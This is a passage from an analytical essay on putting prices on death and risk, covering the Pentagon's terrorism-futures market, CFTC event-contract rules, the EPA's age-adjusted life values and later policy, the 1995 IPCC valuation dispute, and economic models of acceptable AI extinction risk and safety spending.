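A related complaint was that people would profit from death, whether or not the market tempted anyone to cause it. Oil traders already gain or lose money from wars, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq the oil price included a premium for the likely fighting. But an airline that buys oil futures is protecting itself against a loss, whereas PAM's traders could protect themselves against almost nothing with $100. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that terrorism futures would let a wealthy elite insure itself and leave other Americans exposed. Looney correctly answers that the betting limits made this very unlikely, but the same limits meant that PAM could be defended only as a source of information, not as insurance.

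That makes manipulation more important. A hostile government might buy contracts to move a price and mislead the Pentagon. Net Exchange began laboratory experiments on this problem at the start. The usual reply is that informed traders can easily profit from a false price, and their trades correct it. But PAM's low limit on bets weakens that correction, because each informed trader could bet only a few dollars. Deceiving the Pentagon might easily be worth more to a foreign government than the $50,000 that PAM had set aside for all its traders. Higher stakes would attract more people to correct a false price, but they would also bring back the temptation to cause the event being bet on.

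Even honest traders can all make the same mistake. Admirers of markets often cite the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, after which investors sold shares of Morton Thiokol, the firm that had made the faulty part, months before an official panel identified the cause. Looney contrasts this with the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when shares of Thiokol's new owner fell by about 11.7% and those of Lockheed Martin by about 3%, although attention later turned to foam from a fuel tank that Lockheed had made. Traders had apparently remembered the previous disaster. They can also price only the events that somebody has thought to list, and few people before September 2001 would have listed hijacked airliners hitting the World Trade Center.

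Another worry was that a public market might warn the enemy. If the price of a contract on an assassination jumped, the plotters would learn that somebody had talked. Looney discusses the further difficulty that traders would not bid the price up if they foresaw that the government would respond by protecting the target, so the warning might never appear. He considers that difficulty a straw man because PAM was unlikely to offer such contracts, and it hardly matters for a yearly growth figure. The size of the bets makes little difference to the worry about warning the enemy, but secrecy would help. Looney suggested an internal market for government analysts. Hanson's team had considered one but gave up because the law made it hard for agencies to pay each other conditional sums and no single agency was keen.

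Many critics found the market indecent. One newspaper headlined its article "No betting on blood", and others called the plan ghoulish. Fiske and Tetlock's theory would explain this as anger at market pricing where it does not belong, and lowering the stakes does not remove that anger. A ten-dollar bet on a stranger's death may even seem worse than a large one, since the bettor does not need the money. The objection seems a strong reason to leave out casualties and assassinations, but it is a poor reason to cancel a market in Saudi economic growth. A November 2003 news report, cited in Wikipedia's *Policy Analysis Market*, said that a private firm would restart the project the next year without contracts on violence.

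Looney thinks that PAM would have worked best on broad political and economic conditions and been much less useful on immediate threats. Without those contracts, the Pentagon could still have learned something from the part of the market that offended few people, but it would have learned less about the kind of attacks that had made Congress want better intelligence.

### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

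Hanson tried to settle the argument with statistics. In a 2005 draft called *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, he took 396 pieces of media coverage and had independent raters score each one from least to most favourable on a seven-point scale. He then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed:

- the article mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge of PAM
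- it appeared longer after the first uproar
- it was longer
- it was news and not opinion
- the periodical was prestigious
- the periodical came out less often, for example monthly instead of daily

All six signs were associated with a more favourable impression. The abstract, which the blog post *terrorism futures* reprints, adds that a model combining the signs predicted a solidly favourable impression from a 2,000-word news article that appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days after the uproar and mentioned an insider. Econlib's post concluded that the more journalists knew, the better they liked the market.

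Hanson had helped design PAM, and DARPA had paid for his research, so he had an interest in this result. Using independent raters makes it less likely that he scored the articles to suit himself, but it doesn't address the choice of signs, none of which measures what a journalist knew. For example, a reporter who quotes an insider has heard the insider's side of the story. Critics also had less reason to keep writing after they had won, which would leave the later coverage to people who still found the idea interesting. An Econlib reader offered a blunter explanation, that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea.

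The study still suggests that part of the outrage rested on a mistake. The first reports repeated the claim about bets on individual attacks. Journalists with more time could find out that it was wrong, and this correction probably explains some of the improvement in the coverage. That would not show that the market was a good idea, or that people who understood it had no reason to object.

### Rules for commercial markets

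Commercial exchanges now offer contracts on many kinds of events, and in the United States the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) decides which ones they may list. Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook* quotes the statute, which lets the commission prohibit contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The commission may also add similar activities to that list.

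In 2011 the commission used this power to ban all five categories, without defining them or specifically requiring the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for. Nearly every attempt to apply the ban has caused a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill (2026). The ban is hard to apply to, for example, a contract on whether a president will leave office by June, which doesn't mention assassination but would pay out if the president were assassinated before then. The commission proposed new rules in 2024, withdrew them in February 2026 and proposed others that June, which PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026) reported as a crackdown on war and terror bets.

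The commission has now approved a final version of the rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (4 December 2026). The rule replaces the automatic ban with a review of each contract, but the commission expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. A review must begin within ten days of listing and normally ends by day 90. If the commission has issued no order by then, the exchange may keep the contract.

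When it reviews a contract, the commission will consider how useful the contract is for hedging and price discovery, how easily people could manipulate it, and whether traders might misuse confidential information. EconoTimes lists no factor about decency, though Congress may have already addressed that by singling out war and assassination in the statute. If a company proposed PAM today, the contracts on economic growth would raise little difficulty under this rule. The casualty markets would be harder to defend, at least where the casualties came from war or terrorism, and a contract on Arafat's assassination would almost certainly fail.

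The commission's concern about confidential information also exposes a conflict in DARPA's original idea, which was that people with private knowledge would trade and so put that knowledge into the price. A soldier who bets on a raid before joining it does make the price more accurate, but he also makes the raid more dangerous. Few soldiers would have bothered at PAM's stakes, but on a commercial exchange with high limits the same bet could be worth a great deal.

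### Why a market on human extinction cannot pay its winners

A prediction market makes people risk money on their beliefs, but it can't test their P(doom) because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. This problem is simpler than any of the objections to PAM. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2036. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening would normally pay up to 10 cents for a $1 contract on it, but has no financial reason to buy this one at any price. The seller keeps the buyer's money if humanity survives and has no use for it otherwise. The price therefore falls towards zero whatever traders believe, and an observer who read it as a probability would conclude that there was no danger.

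Critics of PAM raised a milder form of this problem. Traders might doubt that Congress would let anyone collect on a bet that the September 2001 attacks would happen, and prices would partly reflect that doubt. Looney replies that PAM would not have listed such a contract, and that a government that refused to pay would have destroyed its own market. If traders think an event has a 10% chance of happening, and that they have a 50% chance of being paid if it does, a contract that pays $1 is worth about 5 cents. A contract on extinction is worth nothing at any probability, because the chance of being paid is zero.

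Two people can get around this by reversing the order of payment. The one who fears extinction takes money now and repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. If the ordinary interest rate is 5% a year, a borrower who ignores extinction would agree to repay about $163 on a ten-year loan of $100. A borrower who gives extinction a 10% chance expects only a 90% chance of having to repay, and so would promise up to $181. The extra $18 reflects that borrower's estimate of the risk of extinction. But a lender who thinks extinction impossible, and sees a 10% chance that the borrower will never repay, would also ask for $181, so an outsider could not tell from the agreed sum which risk it reflected.

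A market could instead list a disaster that leaves most people alive, such as an AI accident that kills a million. Such a contract can pay its winners, and the statute does not list AI accidents as such, although a contract that settled on an illegal act or a war would fall under the commission's review. But its price would not estimate the odds of extinction. To derive those odds from the price, somebody would have to judge how often a disaster of that size would go on to kill everyone, and no trader could collect on being right about that. The contract would also pay its holders when a million people died, which is close to what the senators had accused the Pentagon of planning.

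## The US environmental agency's lower value for people over 70

Less than three months before the Pentagon cancelled its market, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also dropped a calculation after public protests. In one analysis of an air pollution bill, its economists had started from a value for people over 70 that was 37% lower than for everyone younger. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting any money value on the deaths it prevents by cutting fine particles and ozone, two widespread pollutants.

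### How economists value a small risk

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $500 to remove it. Together they would pay $5 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. *Valuing Reductions in Mortality Risk*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that the value of a statistical life (VSL) for this group is therefore $5 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk gives the same answer ($500 / 0.0001 = $5,000,000). Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which of the 10,000 people would have died.

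Most of the figures come from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and the rest from surveys that ask people what they would pay to be safer. In 2002 the EPA averaged the results of 26 studies, 21 of wages and five surveys, and got $6 million in 1999 prices.

EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002), which sets out the method, says that these studies fit air pollution imperfectly. The right figure might be higher, because manual workers may mind risk less than other people do and people don't choose to breathe dirty air, but it might be lower, because pollution mostly kills people older than those workers. The amount people will pay also depends on their income, so using the method means accepting the existing distribution of income and produces lower values in poorer countries.

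The agency still advises using $7.4 million, in 2006 prices, for everybody regardless of age or income. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. A parent might give up everything to save a child and still refuse to pay $500 for a slightly safer car. The agency worried that the name "value of a statistical life" made it sound like a mugger demanding your money or your life. In 2010 it proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, measured in dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. This would change $7.4 million to $7.40, which sounds much less like the price of a person, but leave the totals in its analyses the same.

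### Two analyses of one bill

The bill was President George W. Bush's Clear Skies Act of 2002, which would have cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70%. The EPA's analysts estimated its benefits in two ways. In the main analysis, they valued every death at $6 million. In the alternative analysis, they changed several assumptions. They used only the five surveys, whose estimates averaged $3.7 million, and multiplied that average by 0.63 for older people to get $2.3 million. They also ignored the effects of long-term exposure, which lowered the estimated number of deaths prevented by about 40%.

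The analysts then took a further step that the public argument mostly overlooked. They assumed that pollution shortens most victims' lives by five years, whatever their age, so they needed a value for each year. They spread the $3.7 million over 35 remaining years and the $2.3 million over ten, counting later years for less:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, value per death | $6 million | $6 million |
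| Alternative, starting value | $3.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Years the analysts spread it over | 35 | 10 |
| Value per year of life | $163,000 | $258,000 |
| Value of a death that costs five years | $0.79 million | $1.25 million |

The alternative analysis started by valuing an older person's death 37% below a younger person's, but by the end of the calculation the older person's death counted for more. Before adjustments for delay and rising incomes, both values were far below those in the main analysis, by 79% for older people and 87% for younger ones. Younger people therefore had at least as much reason to complain. A 40-year-old killed by pollution may lose several decades of life, and the analysts warned that the five years they assumed could be too few for some victims.

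The agency expected the bill to cost $6.5 billion in 2020, and the benefits exceeded the costs in both analyses, so the age adjustment did not change whether the bill looked worthwhile. But a lower estimate of benefits could make a stricter bill look too expensive.

### The protests

In 2003 the EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, and her staff held six public sessions to hear how the agency could better protect older Americans. *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003), by the campaign group Center for Effective Government, reports that activists attacked the lower value at sessions from Tampa to Los Angeles. Protesters at a Los Angeles session wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off". The Los Angeles Times article *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* quotes Jim Dawson, 67, who had brought his mother in her wheelchair and asked what family would "put a price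 on the life of a grandparent".

Dawson made the weighing objection, but he also objected that the government counted an older life as 63% of a younger one. The second complaint probably explains more of the anger, because the EPA had been pricing lives since the 1980s. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, people expected the state to treat citizens equally, as it does when each gets one vote, but found it pricing their lives by age. A leaflet in Baltimore said that seniors were worth three-fifths of a person, a reference to how the original US Constitution counted slaves.

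*Cost of Living*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that environmental groups encouraged the seniors' organisations. The environmental groups had a practical motive, because pollution mainly harms older people, so valuing their lives less weakens the case for almost any clean-air rule. This motive does not make the protesters wrong, but it means that some wanted an equal price and others wanted no price at all.

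At the last session, in Baltimore on 7 May, Whitman promised that the EPA would not use age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. John Graham, whose White House office reviewed federal regulations and had encouraged the method, admitted only to technical concerns about the formula and said the overall approach was valid. In a letter of 20 May, Senator Joe Lieberman called the discount "immoral and discriminatory" and asked why the government had used a formula it now admitted was flawed. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003) reproduces the letter.

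### A moral objection and a technical one

Lieberman had a good technical case as well as a moral one. The 0.63 ratio came from a 1982 British survey by the economist Michael Jones-Lee. He found a ratio of 0.92 in a later study, which would have valued an older person at $3.4 million instead of $2.3 million. The EPA's analysts knew of both and chose 0.63 to show the largest effect that age could have. That was reasonable as a test of how much the assumption mattered, but not as a way to choose a value that people would read as the government's opinion.

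In April 2002 Resources for the Future released an American study that found that the amount people would pay did not vary meaningfully with age. Jones-Lee told a newspaper that he would no longer argue for his 1982 figure. On 30 May 2003 Graham cited the new evidence in a memo advising the EPA to drop the factor and use one VSL for all ages, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003).

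The moral and technical objections were both reasons to withdraw the discount, so we cannot tell from this episode which persuaded the government. This matters because the evidence has since changed. Kuminoff and Saha (2023) studied medical spending by Americans aged 67 to 97 and its effect on their survival. They found that the VSL averaged less than $1 million and fell with age. Graham's stated reason for dropping the discount would be weaker today, but somebody who thinks the state must value citizens equally would have no reason to reconsider. Economists still disagree, and *A Tale of the Tails* calls the various discounts for older people arbitrary.

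Reason defends the discount without relying on any survey. The article argues that black children do not grow up to be white adults, but every old person was once young, so a lower value in old age affects everyone in turn. That is a fair answer for people who will live their whole lives under the policy, but it is less fair to those who were already 75 in 2003, because they would have received only the lower value.

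Graham's memo still told agencies to show results per year of life as well as per life, but with a larger value per year for older people. The White House made this general guidance in September 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Center for Effective Government objected that older people's lives would still be valued less because they have fewer years left. At the 3% discount rate the EPA used, an agency would have to value each year about two and a half times as highly for someone with ten years left as for someone with 35 to give their lives equal value. As the group says, there would be no point in counting years if agencies adjusted the values to make all lives equal.

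### Should governments price life at all?

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling rejected putting a dollar value on lives at all in their book *Priceless* (2004). They argued that life and health are not for sale, so markets cannot show what they are worth, and that wage studies mostly record what workers with few choices accept. They also thought the word "statistical" was misleading, because the people who die from pollution are real even if nobody can identify them. Adding everything up in dollars, they said, hides who suffers and who profits. They preferred laws that require industry to use the best pollution controls it can, without asking whether each life saved is worth the money.

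Viscusi defends pricing in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, arguing that society has to value risks because its resources are limited. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the VSL respects people's own choices. If each of the 10,000 people in the example would pay at most $500 to remove the risk, a rule that costs each of them $900 makes them worse off by their own judgment. Sunstein also defends counting years of life, because a policy can only extend a life, not save it permanently.

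Sunstein's argument works best when the people protected also pay for the protection. With pollution, a company often imposes the risk on its neighbours, who can reasonably ask why their protection should depend on what they would pay for it. The Reason article defends age adjustment but similarly argues that everyone has an equal right not to be beaten in the street, even if some people would pay an attacker more to go away. It also notes that rights are hard to apply to a small risk from dirty air, since every car and power station creates one. Ackerman and Heinzerling's preferred rule is hard to apply too, because somebody must still decide how much a company can afford before a control stops being feasible.

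### Does refusing a price leave a hidden one?

Supporters of pricing often reply that an agency that refuses to put a price on life still uses one implicitly. If a rule costs $50 million and prevents five deaths, officials who adopt it spend $10 million per death prevented. If they reject it, they have apparently decided that preventing a death is worth less than that. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) reports that values in individual rules ranged from $70,000 per life saved, for a 1980 regulation of space heaters, to $132 million, for a 1979 Food and Drug Administration rule.

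The reply is right that every such decision has a cost per death, whether or not anybody calculates it, but officials may not have had a price in mind. Adopting the $50 million rule shows only that they didn't think $10 million per death was too much. They may have adopted it because the law required it or because the victims were children.

The wide range of costs is a bigger problem for opponents of pricing. The money that prevented one death under the most expensive rule could have prevented almost 1,900 deaths at the space heater rule's cost per death, if there had been enough dangerous heaters to regulate. But an official could find this waste without pricing a life, by comparing costs per death prevented, as the careful company did in Baron and Gurmankin's experiment.

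Even the costs per death prevented depend on disputed choices. Heinzerling has criticised tables of this kind because their compilers discount deaths that a rule would prevent in the future. At 7% a year, preventing a death in 30 years counts as preventing 0.13 of a death today. A rule against a cancer that takes 30 years to kill then looks more than seven times as expensive per life saved as it would without discounting.

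### What the agency does now

In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop counting the economic damage from climate change unless the law plainly required it. In January 2026, in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) for gas turbines, EPA said that its past estimates of air pollution benefits had given the public a false sense of precision. The agency said it would stop putting money values on the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models, though it would still estimate the emissions. In *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved When Setting Rules on Air Pollution*, Joselow (2026) reports that, according to an internal email, political appointees planned to add this language to all new clean-air rules. EPA has not renounced the value of a statistical life (VSL) itself, and its website still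 recommends $7.4 million.

The EPA raised the basis objection against its own number. It criticizes analysts for multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton when they lack the time for detailed modelling. This criticism has some force, because a ton released near a city does more harm than one released far from people. The EPA also doubts the estimated benefits of making air cleaner than the legal standard. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the evidence shows no safe level of fine particles, and that the EPA has published ranges for decades. The agency also helped to survey experts about how many deaths the particles cause, and included their answers in dozens of analyses.

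Doubt about the size of a benefit is not a reason to leave it out of the analysis. The EPA's central estimates for its 2024 limit on fine particles were $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits in 2032, according to Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. Even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits thirtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

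The agency also treats costs and benefits differently, because it still states costs in dollars even though they are uncertain too. It expects looser limits on some efficient gas turbines to save their owners between $53 million and $106 million in total, at a 3% discount rate. It acknowledges that these turbines will emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles and ozone, but puts no value on the harm. At the agency's own recommended VSL, about $11.5 million in 2024 prices, between five and nine early deaths would cancel the saving, or somewhat more if they came decades later. The analysis does not show whether the extra emissions would cause more or fewer deaths than that.

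An EPA spokeswoman told Joselow that the agency still considers health even though it does not put a dollar value on it. An official could read about the deaths and give them great weight, but officials who must justify a rule by its costs and benefits now have a dollar figure for only the costs. Richard Revesz, who ran Graham's old office under President Biden, said that nobody could justify a health rule by looking only at what it costs industry. Other lawyers told Joselow that the change might make weaker limits harder to defend in court, because the Supreme Court said in 2015 that an agency that considers either costs or benefits must consider both.

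Dropping the price has therefore probably lowered the weight the agency gives to lives wherever it compares them with costs. It need not have that effect under laws that forbid the comparison, such as the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to set national air quality standards that protect health without considering cost. This is close to what Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted. According to Jones (2026), in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, a federal appeals court upheld the 2024 limit on fine particles in June 2026. The limit therefore survived even though the agency had stopped pricing the deaths it would prevent.

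Groups outside the government still publish prices. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the health losses from repealing vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion. The government can dispute that figure, but it no longer produces its own.

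## Pricing worldwide losses: the 1995 climate report and AI extinction

In 2003, critics complained that the EPA had valued an older American at 63% of a younger one. Governments had objected to a much wider gap in 1995, after economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, valued some deaths in poor countries at a fifteenth of a death in a rich one. Economists have since put similar prices on human extinction by AI, and hardly anyone has protested.

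### Why a death cost less in a poor country

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is lower for people with lower incomes. Suppose someone earning $30,000 a year would pay $150 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Their VSL is then $1.5 million. Someone earning $3,000 a year who would pay the same share of their income would pay $15, so their VSL is $150,000.

The economist Samuel Fankhauser had used those two values, one for deaths in the United States or Europe and the other for deaths in countries such as China. A team led by David Pearce of University College London drew on his work for a chapter of the IPCC's second big report, due in 1995. The team estimated that damage would equal 1.5–2% of world output in the year when carbon dioxide reached twice its pre-industrial level, probably around 2050 or 2060.

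The Global Commons Institute, a small London campaign group, redid the sums in a dossier for the governments, Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). Its figures imply that the economists expected about 38,000 deaths a year in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and about 200,000 elsewhere. Some 84% of the deaths therefore fell outside the OECD but made up only 30% of the money value of all the deaths. The yearly damage depends on the value chosen as follows (the middle row is worked out from the institute's other figures):

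| Value of a death | OECD | Other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with income | $249 billion | $132 billion | $381 billion |
| World average, about $345,000 | $205 billion | $176 billion | $381 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $249 billion | $407 billion | $656 billion |

### The campaign and the deadlock

In June 1994, Aubrey Meyer, who ran the institute's campaign, began collecting signatures for a protest letter. Green politicians, Indian scientists and some of the IPCC's own lead authors signed it. The institute called the method "the economics of genocide". The signatories also pointed out that, per head, the United States and Europe were at least ten times more responsible for the damage than China.

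Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, joined the critics in March 1995, just before the first conference of the UN climate treaty's member countries. He wrote to fellow ministers that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory" and that harm to people must count equally wherever they lived.

The dispute peaked in Geneva that July. *Choppy weather at climate meet* (India Environment Portal, 1995) reports that five governments, including those of India, China and Brazil, complained of mistakes in the economists' work. *Global row over value of human life* (Pearce, 1995) reports that delegates vetoed the chapter's summary and asked for the same value for everyone's life, preferably the higher one. The IPCC's rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, which its authors would not change.

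David Pearce told the reporter that this was "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said that the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He added that averaging the values would hardly change the overall conclusions and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest value everywhere. He was right that averaging does not change the world total, as the table's middle row shows. But it raises the share of the damage outside the OECD from 35% to 46%, which mattered because the governments were negotiating over who should bear the burden.

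Meyer feared the unequal values would justify doing nothing, because the chapter put the damage at no more than 2% of world output while cutting emissions would cost more than 2%. Valuing every death at $1.5 million raises the damage by 72%, to about 2.6–3.4%, which could have reversed that comparison. Pearce denied that his chapter argued for inaction and said he had often called for action.

A lower value can make sense when a poor country spends its own money because, as Sunstein argues, a rule should not cost people more than they would pay for the safety. Climate change is different because rich countries had caused most of the danger. In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, Meyer and Cooper (1995) later argued that economists should ask what victims would accept as compensation, since their income does not limit that sum. This seems the better question when one group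 imposes a risk on another. The paper's estimate that damage would reach 12–130% of world output is much less persuasive, and it also depends on higher temperatures, extra kinds of damage and rich-country prices for things like wetland.

### What later reports did

The governments eventually approved a summary that distanced the IPCC from the chapter. The *Summary for Policymakers* says that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and that some people reject pricing the risk of death on ethical grounds. It warns that using rich-country values everywhere would multiply the estimated damage several times, a bigger increase than the institute had calculated. But it reports total damage of a few per cent of world output, based on studies that nearly all valued lives unequally.

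Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* (2007) says that the authors had to redo the analysis and that the report came out six months late. It also says, wrongly, that nobody at the IPCC had dared touch the subject since. The IPCC's 2001 report recalled the controversy and described a single world value of about $1 million in a section called *The Use of Average Damages*. Economists can justify a single value by giving extra weight to poor people's money. If a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income, the $150,000 in the earlier example becomes $1.5 million and the two lives count equally.

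The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeated the advice to treat all human beings as equal. For its next report, the IPCC commissioned a chapter on ethics as well as economics, Kolstad, Urama and colleagues' *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts* (2014). The philosopher John Broome was one of its authors. Yet according to Climate Home News's *IPCC: specific costs of climate change impacts still unclear*, a summary from the same round of reports warned that estimates of disaster losses were too low, partly because lives are hard to price. A total that leaves out deaths values them at zero, so anyone who reads only the total gets a worse answer than the one the protesters had attacked.

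### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

AI may bring great wealth and may also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used two simple models to ask how much of that risk the wealth would justify. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

In the first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a typical person has left, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the person consumes. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should keep using the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12% and they should stop at once. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up".

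As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which measures how fast extra money loses its value to them. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, though they have only a 67% chance (e^−0.4) of surviving that long. When it is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

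Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three possible prizes:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles their lifespans, the population will eventually double, and someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get there. That conclusion depends on treating extra years for some people as full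 compensation for killing everybody else. It also assumes that the choice is now or never, and Jones notes that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better.

The models also raise the same problem as the 1995 climate report. Jones points out that poorer people would accept larger gambles, since they have more to gain from growth and, in these models, a year of life is worth fewer years of their consumption. But a country cannot choose its own extinction risk the way it chooses its road safety rules. If a poor majority would accept a 20% risk of extinction and a rich minority only 2%, both would face whatever risk the developers took, and the models provide no way to decide whose preference should count.

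### How much should we pay to reduce the risk?

Jones's next paper takes AI's arrival for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The basic calculation in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, needs only three numbers:

- Value of a statistical life: $10,000,000
- Risk of death from AI: 1%
- Value of removing that risk: $10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

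American GDP is about $85,000 per person a year, so removing the risk is worth more than a year's income. Spread over 20 years, that value comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of income. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He concedes nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

This is the value of removing the whole risk. A sensible budget also depends on how much of the risk money can remove, which nobody knows. In his main case, Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1%,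 but it was zero in about a third of them. It would also be zero in the main case if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, so a tenfold disagreement about the odds of extinction can determine whether the model supports any spending.

The 15.8% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own assumptions. Under them, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would cut the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years, which would make the recommendation much too high.

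A smaller budget of 1% of GDP a year for ten years may be worthwhile, but not on Jones's main assumptions if only people now alive are counted. It would cost about $8,500 per person, so to be worth the money it would have to cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. On those assumptions, it would cut the chance by only about 0.034 points. The spending would have to be two and a half times as effective, or the starting risk about 2.5%, to justify this budget. Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter that at least 1% a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

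Other economists have reached high figures using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid extinction by AI, even at the very low odds given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this estimate assumes that the sacrifice would remove the risk completely, and no available measure can guarantee that.

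### Where the method breaks down

Economists measure the VSL on small risks. A VSL of $10 million means that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Jones's basic calculation assumes that they would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, but many people could not. At a 10% risk, the sum is $1 million, which most people will never have. The compensation they would demand for accepting the risk rises faster than the risk itself, until no sum is enough. Meyer and Cooper noted in 1995 that analysts normally price individual risks below 1%, and that people abandon pricing and treat life as infinitely valuable once the risk is high enough. Jones's 1% is at the edge of that range, and many estimates of P(doom) are far above it.

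Compensation is also difficult because extinction would leave nobody to pay. A company can pay victims' families after an ordinary accident, but it would have to compensate people for the risk of extinction beforehand. At $100,000 each for a 1% risk, which values a life at $10 million, the world's eight billion people would be owed $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. At about $1 million a life, the average value in the IPCC's 2001 report, the total would be $80 trillion, so the choice that divided the delegates in Geneva changes it tenfold.

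The method also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way and would pay the same amount to avoid it. But if 10% die, the other 90% can bury them, raise their children and have more of their own. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that accounting for this would lower the level of risk that is acceptable in his models.

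Future generations cannot pay anything and, as the IPCC's 1995 summary noted, have no influence over today's policies. Economists must therefore decide how much to count them. Jones's main estimate gives them no weight. Adding one future population the size of today's almost doubles his recommended spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The value given to future losses also depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce them. In the IPCC summary's example, $1,000 of damage in a hundred years counts as $370 today at a rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%.

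In Jones's models, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples, because so many future people would enjoy the extra years. A reader who finds that absurd has reason to doubt the method of adding up lives, as well as the numbers Jones put into it.

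### Weitzman's argument about unlimited losses

Even an economist who accepted all of these prices might be unable to calculate an expected loss. In *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can happen when nobody knows how bad the worst case is. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, a 1 in 4 chance of losing $2, a 1 in 8 chance of losing $4, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite.

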